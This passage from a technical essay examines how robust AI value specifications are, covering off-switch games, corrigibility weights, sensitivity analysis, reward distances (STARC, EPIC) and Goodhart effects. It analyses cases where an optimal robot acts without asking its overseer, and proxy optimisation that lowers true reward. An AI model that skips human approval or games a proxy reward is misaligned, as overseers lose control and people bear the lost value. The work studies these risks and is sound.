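A fair comparison gives both models the same overall error rate. In the base case, the stakes-dependent human errs 10% of the time when her unreliability β is about 0.21. Her errors reduce the surplus from asking by only 0.024, compared with 0.090 at a constant error rate, because they fall mainly on low-stakes actions. The surplus is therefore 0.124 instead of 0.058, and the robot keeps asking until her overall error rate reaches about 26%, instead of 16.5%. If people make mistakes 20% of the time, the robot asks under the stakes-dependent model but not under the constant-rate model, and varying p within either model would not reveal this difference. The developer needs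 to sort the trial decisions by stakes, as well as count the errors, to find out whether people's mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise.

### Swapping who knows what

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that premise. In their example, a human wants to delete some files, and her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0. Only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code that is equally likely to be of a legacy or a modern type, and only the robot knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

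| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human makes no mistakes and there is no penalty for asking, but under the best policy the robot still acts without asking her half of the time.

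A tester can then check how far the numbers in the new model can change before the robot's behavior does. The payoff of −1 could fall to −3 before the robot stopped running legacy code without asking. It would then switch itself off when it had legacy code rather than ask, because if it asked in both cases, the human couldn't tell which code she was approving.

Garber and colleagues show that trying to fix this by giving the human more information can backfire. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the robot asks about only one of the two types of code. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, so the human is better off but has less control. Garber and colleagues also prove that extra information never lowers the best achievable payoff if both sides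 play optimally. It can lower the payoff if she ignores what she could infer about the code from the robot's decision to ask.

Changing what the robot can communicate has similar effects. If the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, always asking is optimal again. If it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can turn a robot that always asks into one that hardly ever does. This is a good reason to test small changes to an interface, which a developer might not think of as changes to the value specification.

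### Swapping what the human's choices mean

Both games assume that the human's values form a single scale. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, instead model a human who sends the robot a set of choices from which it must learn her values. They consider two kinds of limited rationality. In one, random noise affects her choices. In the other, she cannot distinguish options with similar values. The main conclusion holds in both cases. If she is imperfect, the robot defers to her only if it is uncertain about her values, but uncertainty alone does not guarantee that it will.

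In each of 1,000 simulations, a robot learned a human's values from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of those values never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty with any of three approximations deferred in some cases, and the accuracy of the approximation made little difference.

The case for deferring to a rational human weakens when she has several values that she cannot trade off against each other, such as taste and health in choosing a recipe. Deferring is never worse on all of those values at once, but it may not be clearly better, so the model can fail to determine what the robot should do. A tester should record this failure as a separate outcome, because the robot's action would depend on a developer's arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

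In a follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational. She may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and the robot will treat the reversal as a mistake. In the base case, such reversals would push up the estimate of p, perhaps past 16.5%, and the robot would then stop asking her because her values conflict. The usual way of collecting preferences for language models has the same weakness, since it makes people pick one of two answers. Letting them answer "I can't compare these" would help separate the two premises.

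### What a proof can replace

A designer can respond to a thin margin by changing the specification so that the premise no longer matters. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does something similar with finite weights. It scores behaviour separately on five "heads": deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises the weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order.

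The weights must also satisfy three gaps, where T is the largest possible size of the task score and k is the smallest nonzero penalty for an irreversible effect:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Tα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Tα₅
- α₄ > (2T/k)α₅

Nayebi proves that in a single decision the optimal agent then always asks, leaves the switch alone, tells no lies and avoids irreversible effects, and pursues the task only after meeting those requirements. The proof shows that any policy that sometimes acts without asking would score higher if it asked instead, because the gain on the first head exceeds the total possible loss on the others.

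The conditions no longer include the human's error rate, so the agent's choice doesn't flip at 16.5% or any other rate. If the human errs 40% of the time and the other values stay at the base case, asking is worse than acting at once by 0.21 per decision, but this agent still asks. It would also ask the toddler in the self-driving car. This is a defect only if the developer wanted deference to vary with the human's competence.

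A second theorem covers heads that the agent has learned imperfectly. Let ε be the planning error plus four times the largest error in the total score. The chance that the agent fails to ask, lies or causes an avoidable irreversible effect is then at most

ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Tα₅, Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Tα₅ and Δ₃ = kα₄ − 2Tα₅. These are safety margins in the weights, and the bound is useful only if they are large compared with the errors.

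For example, take T = 1, k = 0.1 and weights of 70, 50, 41, 40 and 1. The three margins are 16, 40 and 2, so the bound is about 0.59ε. But each head's error is multiplied by its weight, so if every head may be wrong by e, the total score may be wrong by 202e. Even with perfect planning, the bound is then about 475e. To guarantee a failure rate below 1%, each head would have to be accurate to about 0.00002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The true failure rate could be far below the bound, but the theorem would not prove it. Multiplying all the weights by ten does not help, because it also multiplies the errors by ten.

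The accuracy requirement is also stricter than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but the proof assumes a limit on the error in every possible situation. A truthfulness head could have a low average error and still be badly wrong in the rare case where lying is advantageous. Nayebi suggests building that head from factual-accuracy tests, which normally report averages, so a developer would need to search separately for the worst errors.

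The premises become even more demanding over several steps, because behaving well now must outweigh anything the agent could gain later by misbehaving. Even in the most favourable case, the paper's conditions on the weights require the next step to count for less than a third as much as the present one, which is a discount rate of more than 200% per step. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards of agents that look further ahead, but clipping every step to the same range also shrinks the gain from behaving well now, so it cannot satisfy the condition once the next step counts for at least half as much as the present one. The bound also grows with the number of steps, and it guarantees nothing once it exceeds 100%. If each step counts for a third as much as the one before, ten steps multiply the bound by more than 29,000.

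Whether the agent does any good still depends on the human's reliability. Nayebi gives an example in which acting is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human approves every request. The agent always asks first, as the first theorem requires, but does harm every time. The theorem on net benefit therefore assumes a vigilant human, who stops every action whose expected value, given what she knows, is lower than that of switching off. Developers would have to test this assumption with real overseers, including tired ones who have approved the last fifty requests.

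## Changing many premises together

Three small changes to the base case of the off-switch game show how testing premises one at a time can mislead. In the base case, asking beats acting immediately by 0.058.

| Change | Surplus from asking | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value m rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.025 | Ask |
| Human error rate p rises from 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.031 | Ask |
| Cost of asking c rises from 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.048 | Ask |
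| All three at once | −0.013 | Act at once |

Each change stays well inside its own margin, but m uses about 55% of its margin, p about 46% and c about 17%, which is more than 100% in total. Three single margins therefore don't show that all three premises can safely change together. Adding the three separate losses predicts a surplus of −0.012, so almost none of the flip comes from the premises interacting. Where interactions are strong, adding the losses also fails, and the tester has to run the combinations.

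Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. In 57 of them (20%), researchers changed one factor at a time in a nonlinear model. Another 125 papers were unclear about the method or whether the model was linear, and counting those as flawed raises the figure to 65%. The journal version reports that 42% fail to explore the inputs properly.

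Their objection is geometrical. The possible values of three premises form a cube with the base case at its centre. Changing one premise at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half the cube, but with ten premises the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the space.

Volume overstates the problem with one-at-a-time testing for some models. Saltelli and colleagues accept such testing for linear models, which respond to each input in the same way everywhere. The surplus from asking is close to linear over small changes, but the recommendation jumps from one action to another. Saltelli and colleagues also suggest that modellers keep changing one factor at a time because they then know what caused the result, and because a joint test may reveal a wider range of outcomes than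 the model's owner would like.

### Dividing the variation among premises

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the premises together. Its most widely used measures are Sobol indices, which divide the variance of an outcome (its average squared distance from the mean) among the premises. For an outcome Y and a premise Xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the index, the tester fixes the premise Xᵢ at one value, averages the outcome over all the other premises, and repeats this for each value Xᵢ can take. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the outcome's total variance. It is also the share of the total variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of Xᵢ.

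The total index also includes the premise's interactions with the others:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all premises except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total-effect index of Xᵢ is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew every premise except Xᵢ. If the premises are independent, the gap between this index and the first-order index measures the interaction between Xᵢ and the other premises.

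The off-switch game is simple enough to work out by hand. Here, s stays at 1, each of the other three premises has two possible values, and all eight combinations are treated as equally likely.

| m | p | c | Surplus | Does the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.198 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.098 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.019 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.081 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | Yes |
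| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.017 | No |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.150 | No |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.250 | No |

The variance of the surplus is 0.0183. The surplus averages 0.091 in the four rows where p is 0 and −0.116 in the four where p is 0.2. Each average is 0.103 from the overall mean, so their variance is 0.103², or 0.0106, which is 58% of the total. The same calculation gives 27% for m and 14% for c. The remaining 1% comes from an interaction between m and p, because raising the error rate p from 0 to 0.2 lowers the surplus by 0.179 when m is 0.5 but by 0.233 when m is 1.

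The yes-or-no choice can be scored as 1 if the robot asks and 0 otherwise, which gives a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. The robot asks in three of the four rows where p is 0 and in one of the four where p is 0.2, so the two averages are 3/4 and 1/4. Their variance is 1/16, a quarter of the total, so the first-order index of p is 25%. The indices of m and c are also 25%. No pair of premises interacts, so the remaining 25% comes from the interaction of all three.

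| Premise | Surplus: first-order | Surplus: total | Choice: first-order | Choice: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human error rate p | 58% | 59% | 25% | 50% |
| Mean value m | 27% | 28% | 25% | 50% |
| Cost of asking c | 14% | 14% | 25% | 50% |

The robot asks whenever at least two of the three premises take the value that favours asking. The cost therefore affects the outcome only when one of m and p favours asking and the other counts against it. This happens in half of the cases, so its total index is 50%.

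The ranking of the premises therefore depends on which outcome is being predicted. Someone who wants to predict the size of the surplus should measure p first. The three premises matter equally for predicting whether the robot asks. A developer who dropped the cost of asking from the test because it explained only 14% of the surplus would have dropped a premise that determines the recommendation half of the time.

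Shares of variance also don't show how large the variance is, so a premise that accounts for 90% of it may not matter if the variance is tiny. Saltelli and colleagues recommend measuring the overall uncertainty before dividing it up. Here that means first reporting that the robot asks in four of the eight cases.

A premise in a joint test can also be a choice between rules. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, tested different ways of averaging scores alongside different weights. Rankings changed most when geometric averages, which multiply scores together, were combined with equal weights. Testing the weights with ordinary averages alone would have missed this effect. The index normally gives a country's AI policy a weight of 0.6 and the engagement of its civil society organisations only 0.1. In a geometric average, a score of 0.01 multiplies the result by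 0.63 if its weight is 0.1, but by 0.22 if it has an equal weight of one-third.

### Screening a long list

A value specification may have dozens of premises, and most of them may barely matter. Morris screening finds the unimportant ones with relatively few runs of the model. The tester picks a random combination of premises, changes each premise once in turn, and records how much the outcome changes each time, then repeats the process from other random starting points. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) cites a recommendation of four to ten repetitions. With r repetitions and k premises, the method takes r(k + 1) runs.

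Each premise then has two scores. The average size of its effects, ignoring their signs, measures its influence. The standard deviation of its effects shows whether that influence depends on the starting point. In the off-switch table, raising c from 0 to 0.1 always lowers the surplus by 0.1, so the standard deviation is zero. Raising p has a different effect at each value of m, so its standard deviation is positive. A large standard deviation can mean either an interaction or a curved response, and the tester cannot determine which with this method.

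Iooss and Lemaître apply the method to a model of a river and a dyke with eight inputs, using only 45 runs. Three inputs, including the river's width, had no influence, so they held those constant. The other five had roughly linear effects on the height of the flood. Four of them also had strong effects on the cost, which were nonlinear or depended on other inputs.

Their example also shows the danger of relying on a straight-line formula. They fitted one to the results of 100 further runs, and the dyke's height accounted for 26% of the variance in flood height but 0% of the variance in cost, even though Morris screening had shown that it strongly affected cost. A higher dyke costs more to build but prevents expensive floods, so the two effects can cancel in a straight-line fit. Such a fit could also miss the effect of a weight in a value specification if both very low and very high settings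 cause harm.

### How many runs a test needs

Sobol indices take many more runs. The usual procedure draws two independent batches of N random combinations of the premises. For each premise, the tester copies the first batch but takes that premise's values from the second. Only that premise differs between the first batch and the copy, so comparing their results gives its total index. The copy and the second batch share only that premise's values, so comparing their results gives its first-order index. For k premises, this takes N(k + 2) runs.

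With 12 premises and N = 1,000, the Sobol analysis takes 14,000 runs, while Morris screening with ten repetitions takes 130. If each run trains a policy for an hour on one machine, the Sobol analysis takes about 19 months and the screening less than six days. An N of 1,000 may even be too small. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating one input's index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs, although spacing the samples more evenly than random sampling does can sometimes cut the number of runs tenfold. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) cites evidence that Morris scores agree well with total Sobol indices, so it is sensible to screen first and calculate Sobol indices only for the premises that remain.

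If each run still takes too much computation, the tester can fit a surrogate, an approximation built from a limited number of real runs. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that calculating the indices from a surrogate then takes almost no extra computation. *FairSense* (2025), a method for simulating how fair a machine-learning system remains over time, fits a regression with one term for each parameter and one for each pair. Its coefficients are easy to read, but it leaves out interactions among three or more parameters. Such a regression would miss a quarter of the variance in the off-switch game's yes-or-no choice.

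Errors in the surrogate also carry over into the indices. *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments* (2018) relates the error in the indices to how well the surrogate predicts. For a value specification, it seems safer to fit a surrogate to each option's value and then compare the options, because a smooth approximation of the choice itself would blur the boundary where the choice flips.

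### Premises that move together

All these shares assume that the premises vary independently. But a tired person may make more mistakes and also mind interruptions more, so p and c would rise together. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two such premises with equal spread. If they were independent, each would have first-order and total indices of 50%. A correlation of 0.8 raises each first-order index to 90% and lowers each total index to 10%.

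Those numbers are correct but easy to misuse. Learning either premise reveals most of the outcome because it also reveals most of the other premise, so learning the second as well adds little. A tester who discards every premise with a low total index would discard both, even though together they account for all of the variation.

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) examines a measure based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. A premise's Shapley effect is the extra share of variance it explains when added to the premises already known, averaged over every order of adding them. In the example, a premise explains an extra 90% if it comes first and 10% if it comes second, so each has a Shapley effect of 50%. Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to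 100%, even when the premises are correlated.

A premise can have a Shapley effect without causally influencing the outcome. If only one of two premises affects the outcome and their correlation is 0.8, the inactive one has a Shapley effect of 32%. Measuring it would help predict the outcome, but changing it would have no effect. Developers deciding what to fix in a specification need to know whether a premise affects the outcome or only helps predict it.

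### Tests of reward weights in recent AI research

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn rewards, so researchers often check whether the results depend on the exact reward weights. Many still change only one weight at a time, as *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) did for a system that recovers skidding cars. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, perhaps because the driving became too cautious. With 100 trial drives per setting, though, a success rate near 80% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

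*AirNav* (2026), a study of drones that follow written instructions, varied two reward weights together, setting each to 0.5, 1 and 2. Across the nine combinations, the success rate varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the success rate is robust to changes in those two weights over a fourfold range. The other three weights stayed fixed, so the test could not detect interactions with them.

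Training settings can interact with reward weights too. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) found that, for a simulated lunar lander, the range of reward weights that led to successful training shifted with the learning algorithm's settings, and the boundaries of that range were sometimes sharp. If a test retrains the system after every change, a failure may therefore come from a poor training setting rather than the new weight. A tester can separate the two by retuning the training settings for each weight, or by calculating the ideal policy directly when the model is small enough.

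*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) simulated a population under three forms of AI influence and varied four parameters one at a time, at five levels each. The governed system scored highest for ethical cooperation at every level. These tests cover only changes to a single parameter, and the paper acknowledges that finding interactions would take a full factorial design (one that runs every combination) or a Sobol analysis. The full factorial design would have 625 combinations, which might well be feasible in a simulation.

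Recent work on reinforcement learning uses Sobol indices, but often to study something other than the reward. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026) used them to find which inputs most affect a trained policy's output. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) used them to choose among more than 500 parameters of a reactor model. Neither analysis shows whether the agent would behave differently under another view of what is valuable.

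In *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025) come closer by treating the reward itself as uncertain. They study generative flow networks, which build something step by step and produce each finished result with a probability proportional to its reward. In one experiment, the network chooses a catalyst, a base, an aryl halide and an additive for a chemical reaction, and the reward is the predicted yield. They trained 50 networks, each with a yield predictor trained on only 30% of the 4,599 recorded reactions. They summarised the differences between predictors in five numbers, fitted a polynomial to predict the networks' choices from those numbers, and calculated Sobol indices from its coefficients.

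The choice of additive varied about 2.5 times as much as the choice of catalyst, which suggests that a chemist should collect more data on additives. The comparison needs some care because there were 24 possible additives and only four catalysts. The surrogate was also least reliable for the additive. Its 95% intervals contained the choices of newly trained networks only 77% of the time, compared with 100% for the catalyst.

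Another of their experiments used a reward model trained on just 20 labelled examples, a small-scale version of learning a reward from limited human feedback. The network wrote short arithmetic expressions. Under some versions of the reward, it stopped at a certain point with high confidence, and under others it was much less sure. An index based on variance would not show this split in behaviour, so plotting the outcomes is also worthwhile. The surrogate's 95% intervals covered only 68% of the actual results.

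Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues also found that adding correlations between the inputs corrupted the attribution. They report that total indices summed to about 1 across their experiments, which would mean negligible interaction. But for one link in a protein network, they give indices of 0.945 and 0.670 for the only two inputs, which sum to about 1.6. First-order indices of independent inputs cannot sum to more than 1, so either the interaction there is strong or the attribution is wrong.

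### When a limit overrides the weights

A hospital may have a risk score for every patient but enough staff to help only a quarter of them. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, study how ethical weights affect the threshold above which such a system intervenes. Their method minimises

α × (share of high-risk people missed) + β × (share of low-risk people flagged) + γ × (gap between groups)

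The gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of high-risk people the system flags. α, β and γ are the weights on safety, efficiency and equity. If the best threshold would flag more people than capacity allows, the system raises it until the number fits.

Singh and colleagues tested this on data about income, reoffending and diabetes, with three predictive models for each. They describe testing every combination of three safety weights, three efficiency weights and four equity weights, or 36 combinations for each pairing of data and model. When there was capacity for 25% of people, that limit determined the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 configurations. The share was 32.2% at a safety weight of 0.5, 72.1% at a weight of 1, and 100% at 3 or above. Raising capacity to 40% reduced the overall share to 42.1%.

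These numbers do not match the described grid. Nine pairings with 36 combinations each make 324 configurations, and the results include a safety weight of 0.5 and an equity weight of 3, neither of which is in the grid. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the mechanism, which follows from the rule itself.

Suppose the weights favour flagging 400 patients out of 1,000, but there is room for only 250. The system flags the 250 with the highest scores. If a higher equity weight reduces the preferred number to 300, the system still flags the same 250 people, so a one-at-a-time test would show that equity has no effect. If a still higher weight reduces the preferred number to 200, the limit stops binding and the recommendation changes. Singh and colleagues prove that the threshold does not respond to the equity weight as long as the preferred number stays above the limit.

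Averages can hide this pattern. In the reoffending data, raising the equity weight from 0.5 to 3 narrowed the average gap between groups from 0.195 to 0.164 and lowered the average share of high-risk people caught from 32.5% to 26.2%. Configurations in which the limit was binding at both weights contributed nothing to either change, so the effect in the others must have been considerably larger than the average. A tester should report results separately for cases where the limit is binding and where it is not.

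The study also held fixed the structural premise that everyone faces the same threshold. Singh and colleagues chose a single threshold because US law restricts separate ones by race or sex in areas such as hiring. With one threshold and a binding capacity limit, who gets help depends only on the risk scores. Changing the capacity or the predictive model can then matter more than adjusting the ethical weights.

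### How the ranges shape the shares

The 80.8% figure depends on how many large safety weights the tester included in the grid, and Sobol indices depend on the tester's choices in the same way. In the eight-case example, suppose the specification stays the same but the tester considers a wider range of costs plausible, so that the higher cost of asking is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The cost's first-order share of the surplus rises from 14% to 39%, and its share of the choice rises from 25% to 60%, because the robot never asks at the higher cost.

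Probabilities have a similar effect. If the ranges stay the same but the tester lowers the probability of a 0.2 error rate from 50% to 10%, the share of the surplus due to p falls from 58% to 38%. Weighting the values equally is also a choice, and it may not reflect anyone's beliefs.

*An Information-Thermodynamic Accounting Framework for Planetary Biosphere Productivity* (2025) calculates this dependence exactly for a formula with two inputs, (1 − x)/(1 + q). If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and q between 0 and 1/9, x accounts for over 99% of the variance. Extending the range of q to 9 lowers the first-order share of x to 32%. The paper notes that thresholds do not depend on the distribution as shares do. In the off-switch game, the robot likewise stops asking at the same combinations of m, p and c whatever probabilities the tester assigns to them, so those boundaries remain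 useful when people disagree about the probabilities.

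## Measuring the difference between two reward functions

Developers sometimes replace a whole reward function, for example by retraining a learned reward on data from a new group of people or by adopting another team's draft. The change isn't confined to a single premise, so the tester has no margin to report. The tester needs to measure how much the reward function changed, because a flip is a sign of fragility if the change was tiny but unsurprising if the function was completely rewritten.

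The obvious measure, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two lists of rewards, doesn't track differences in behaviour. With a penalty of 1.5 points per near miss, the delivery robot earns 5.5 points a day on the fast route, 4.5 on the slow route and 0 in the depot. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the robot's behaviour, but the new list is about 704 points away from the old one. Multiplying the original list by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two lists only 0.14 points apart, but the robot takes the fast route under the first and stays in the depot under the second.

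### Changes that leave the ordering intact

A better measure has to ignore changes that make no difference to how the reward function orders policies. There are three kinds.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Potential shaping adds a bonus for reaching promising states and takes it back when the agent leaves them. Let γ = 1/(1+d), where d is the discount rate, and let Φ be any function that gives each state a number. Shaping changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ into

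R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bonus γΦ(s′) cancels at the next step, when the agent leaves s′ and loses Φ(s′), discounted by one more factor of γ. Over a whole run, only −Φ(starting state) remains, which is the same for every policy.

Redistribution over next states moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the expected reward. If each trip down a street has a 10% chance of a near miss, the developer can subtract 1.5 points for each near miss or 0.15 points for each trip. Every policy has the same expected total with either penalty.

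In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) rely on their earlier proof that two reward functions order all policies the same way exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

The equivalence holds only for a given discount rate and world model. If the chance of a near miss on that street is really 20%, the fixed penalty of 0.15 points is half what it should be, and the two versions can recommend different routes. Shaping that preserves the ordering at one discount rate can change it at another. A tester who doubts either assumption should repeat the comparison with other discount rates or world models.

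### Building the STARC distance

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, constructed a family of distances that ignore exactly these three changes. The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

1. Among all the reward functions that shaping and redistribution can produce from the original, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, which removes the effect of scaling.
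3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

The delivery robot is an easy case because it faces the same choice every morning. With only one state, shaping can only add the same constant to every route, and redistribution has nothing to act on. The first step therefore amounts to subtracting the average. These are the results for two versions of the near-miss penalty, with the routes in the order fast, slow, depot:

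| | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rewards | 5.5, 4.5, 0 | 2.5, 3.5, 0 |
| After subtracting the average | 2.17, 1.17, −3.33 | 0.50, 1.50, −2.00 |
| After dividing by the length | 0.52, 0.28, −0.80 | 0.20, 0.59, −0.78 |

The last two lists are 0.45 apart, so the STARC distance is 0.22.

The distance equals the sine of half the angle between the two normalised lists. It is 0 for identical orderings and 1 for opposite ones. A distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle, which is typical of unrelated rewards, gives about 0.71. (An appendix to Skalse and Abate's paper calls 0.5 approximately orthogonal, which does not match their formula.)

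Comparing several penalties with the original 1.5 shows what the distance tracks. The last column gives the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, assuming 1.5 is the right penalty.

| Penalty in the new version | Distance from the original | Robot's route | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | Fast | 0% |
| 2.1 | 0.11 | Slow | 18% |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | Slow | 18% |
| 6.5 | 0.92 | Depot | 100% |

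The first two rows have nearly the same distance, but only one has a flip. The distance covers disagreements about every pair of policies, including policies that are not optimal. Suppose the fast route is open on only 70% of days, and the robot must choose between using it on those days (and staying in the depot on the rest) and using the slow route every day. The fast route scores higher with a penalty of 0.5, by 5.95 points to 5.5, but the slow route scores higher with a penalty of 1.5, by 4.5 to 3.85. The two versions therefore disagree, and a road closure would be enough to reveal it. A tester should report flips as well as the distance, since neither determines the other.

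### What the distance guarantees about regret

Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds. Suppose that R₁ is the true reward, and that R₂ scores policy B at least as high as policy A. Then the value lost, according to R₁, by moving from A to B is at most

U × (best total under R₁ − worst total under R₁) × distance

A lower bound of the same form also holds, with a smaller constant L. For any two reward functions, the loss for some pair of policies A and B is at least that large. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

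The constants U and L depend on the environment, so the theorems don't provide a single threshold for an acceptable distance. A distance of 0.1 may be harmless in one environment but lead to high regret in another. In a model small enough to solve, the tester can directly calculate the regret that accompanies a given distance, as in the table above.

In a large environment the tester has to estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues suggest fixing a policy, such as acting at random, then training a network to predict its future reward from each state and using those predictions as the shaping function. They tried this on a simulated robot arm, with distances on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have been at 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for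 the negative of the true reward. The method ranked the rewards correctly but got the sizes of the distances wrong. It makes sense to include a shaped copy and a negated copy in any such test, because their estimates show where the ends of the scale fall in practice.

### EPIC, the older alternative

Adam Gleave and colleagues had introduced a similar distance, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

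R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The expectation is over states S and S′ and actions A that the tester draws independently from fixed distributions. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. It also ranges from 0 to 1, and is about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards.

EPIC does not use the probabilities of moving between states. This is useful when people disagree about how the world works, but it also means that EPIC cannot account for redistribution, so it assigns a positive distance to the two ways of penalising near misses even where they are equivalent. Because EPIC samples states independently, many of the sampled moves are impossible, such as jumping across town in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such moves because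 they were absent from its training data. The distance proposed in that paper, DARD, uses the world's dynamics to avoid some of these moves.

The guarantees differ too. Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC bounds the regret of optimal policies, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as an upper bound on the difference in performance. But Skalse and colleagues show that the bound is proportional to the Euclidean length of the true reward, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies are almost equally good. The bound can then exceed the gap in performance between those policies, which is the most regret possible. EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, because some pairs of rewards rank policies identically in every environment but still have a positive EPIC distance.

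The gap is smaller in practice than the theorems might suggest. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Researchers still use EPIC. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), for example, uses it to score predicted rewards. For a value specification, STARC seems the better default, with EPIC as a second check when the world model is in dispute.

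### Why pushing harder can hurt

The damage from optimising the wrong reward function depends on how hard the agent optimises, as well as on the distance between that function and the right one. Goodhart's law is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of how this happens.

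Each policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists form a convex shape with flat sides, and a policy's total reward is a linear function of its list. An optimiser that starts inside the shape moves in the direction that raises the proxy (the reward it was given) fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. When the optimiser reaches a side, it has to move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward while the proxy keeps rising.

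In the delivery robot example, a policy is a division of days between three routes, so the possible policies form a triangle. Suppose the robot starts with an equal division and optimises a penalty of 1.5 when the right penalty is 2.5.

| Point on the path | Fast | Slow | Depot | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| Reaches the side of the triangle | 55% | 45% | 0% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
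| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.50 | 2.50 |

At first the robot mostly learns to leave the depot, which raises the reward under either penalty. After that, the only way to raise the proxy reward further is to replace slow days with fast ones, which lowers the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in grid worlds, cliff walks, trees and random environments, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments. Drops were less likely when the angle was small, and less severe for agents that discounted the future heavily.

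They also derive a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved within the shape) < sin θ × (length of the proxy)

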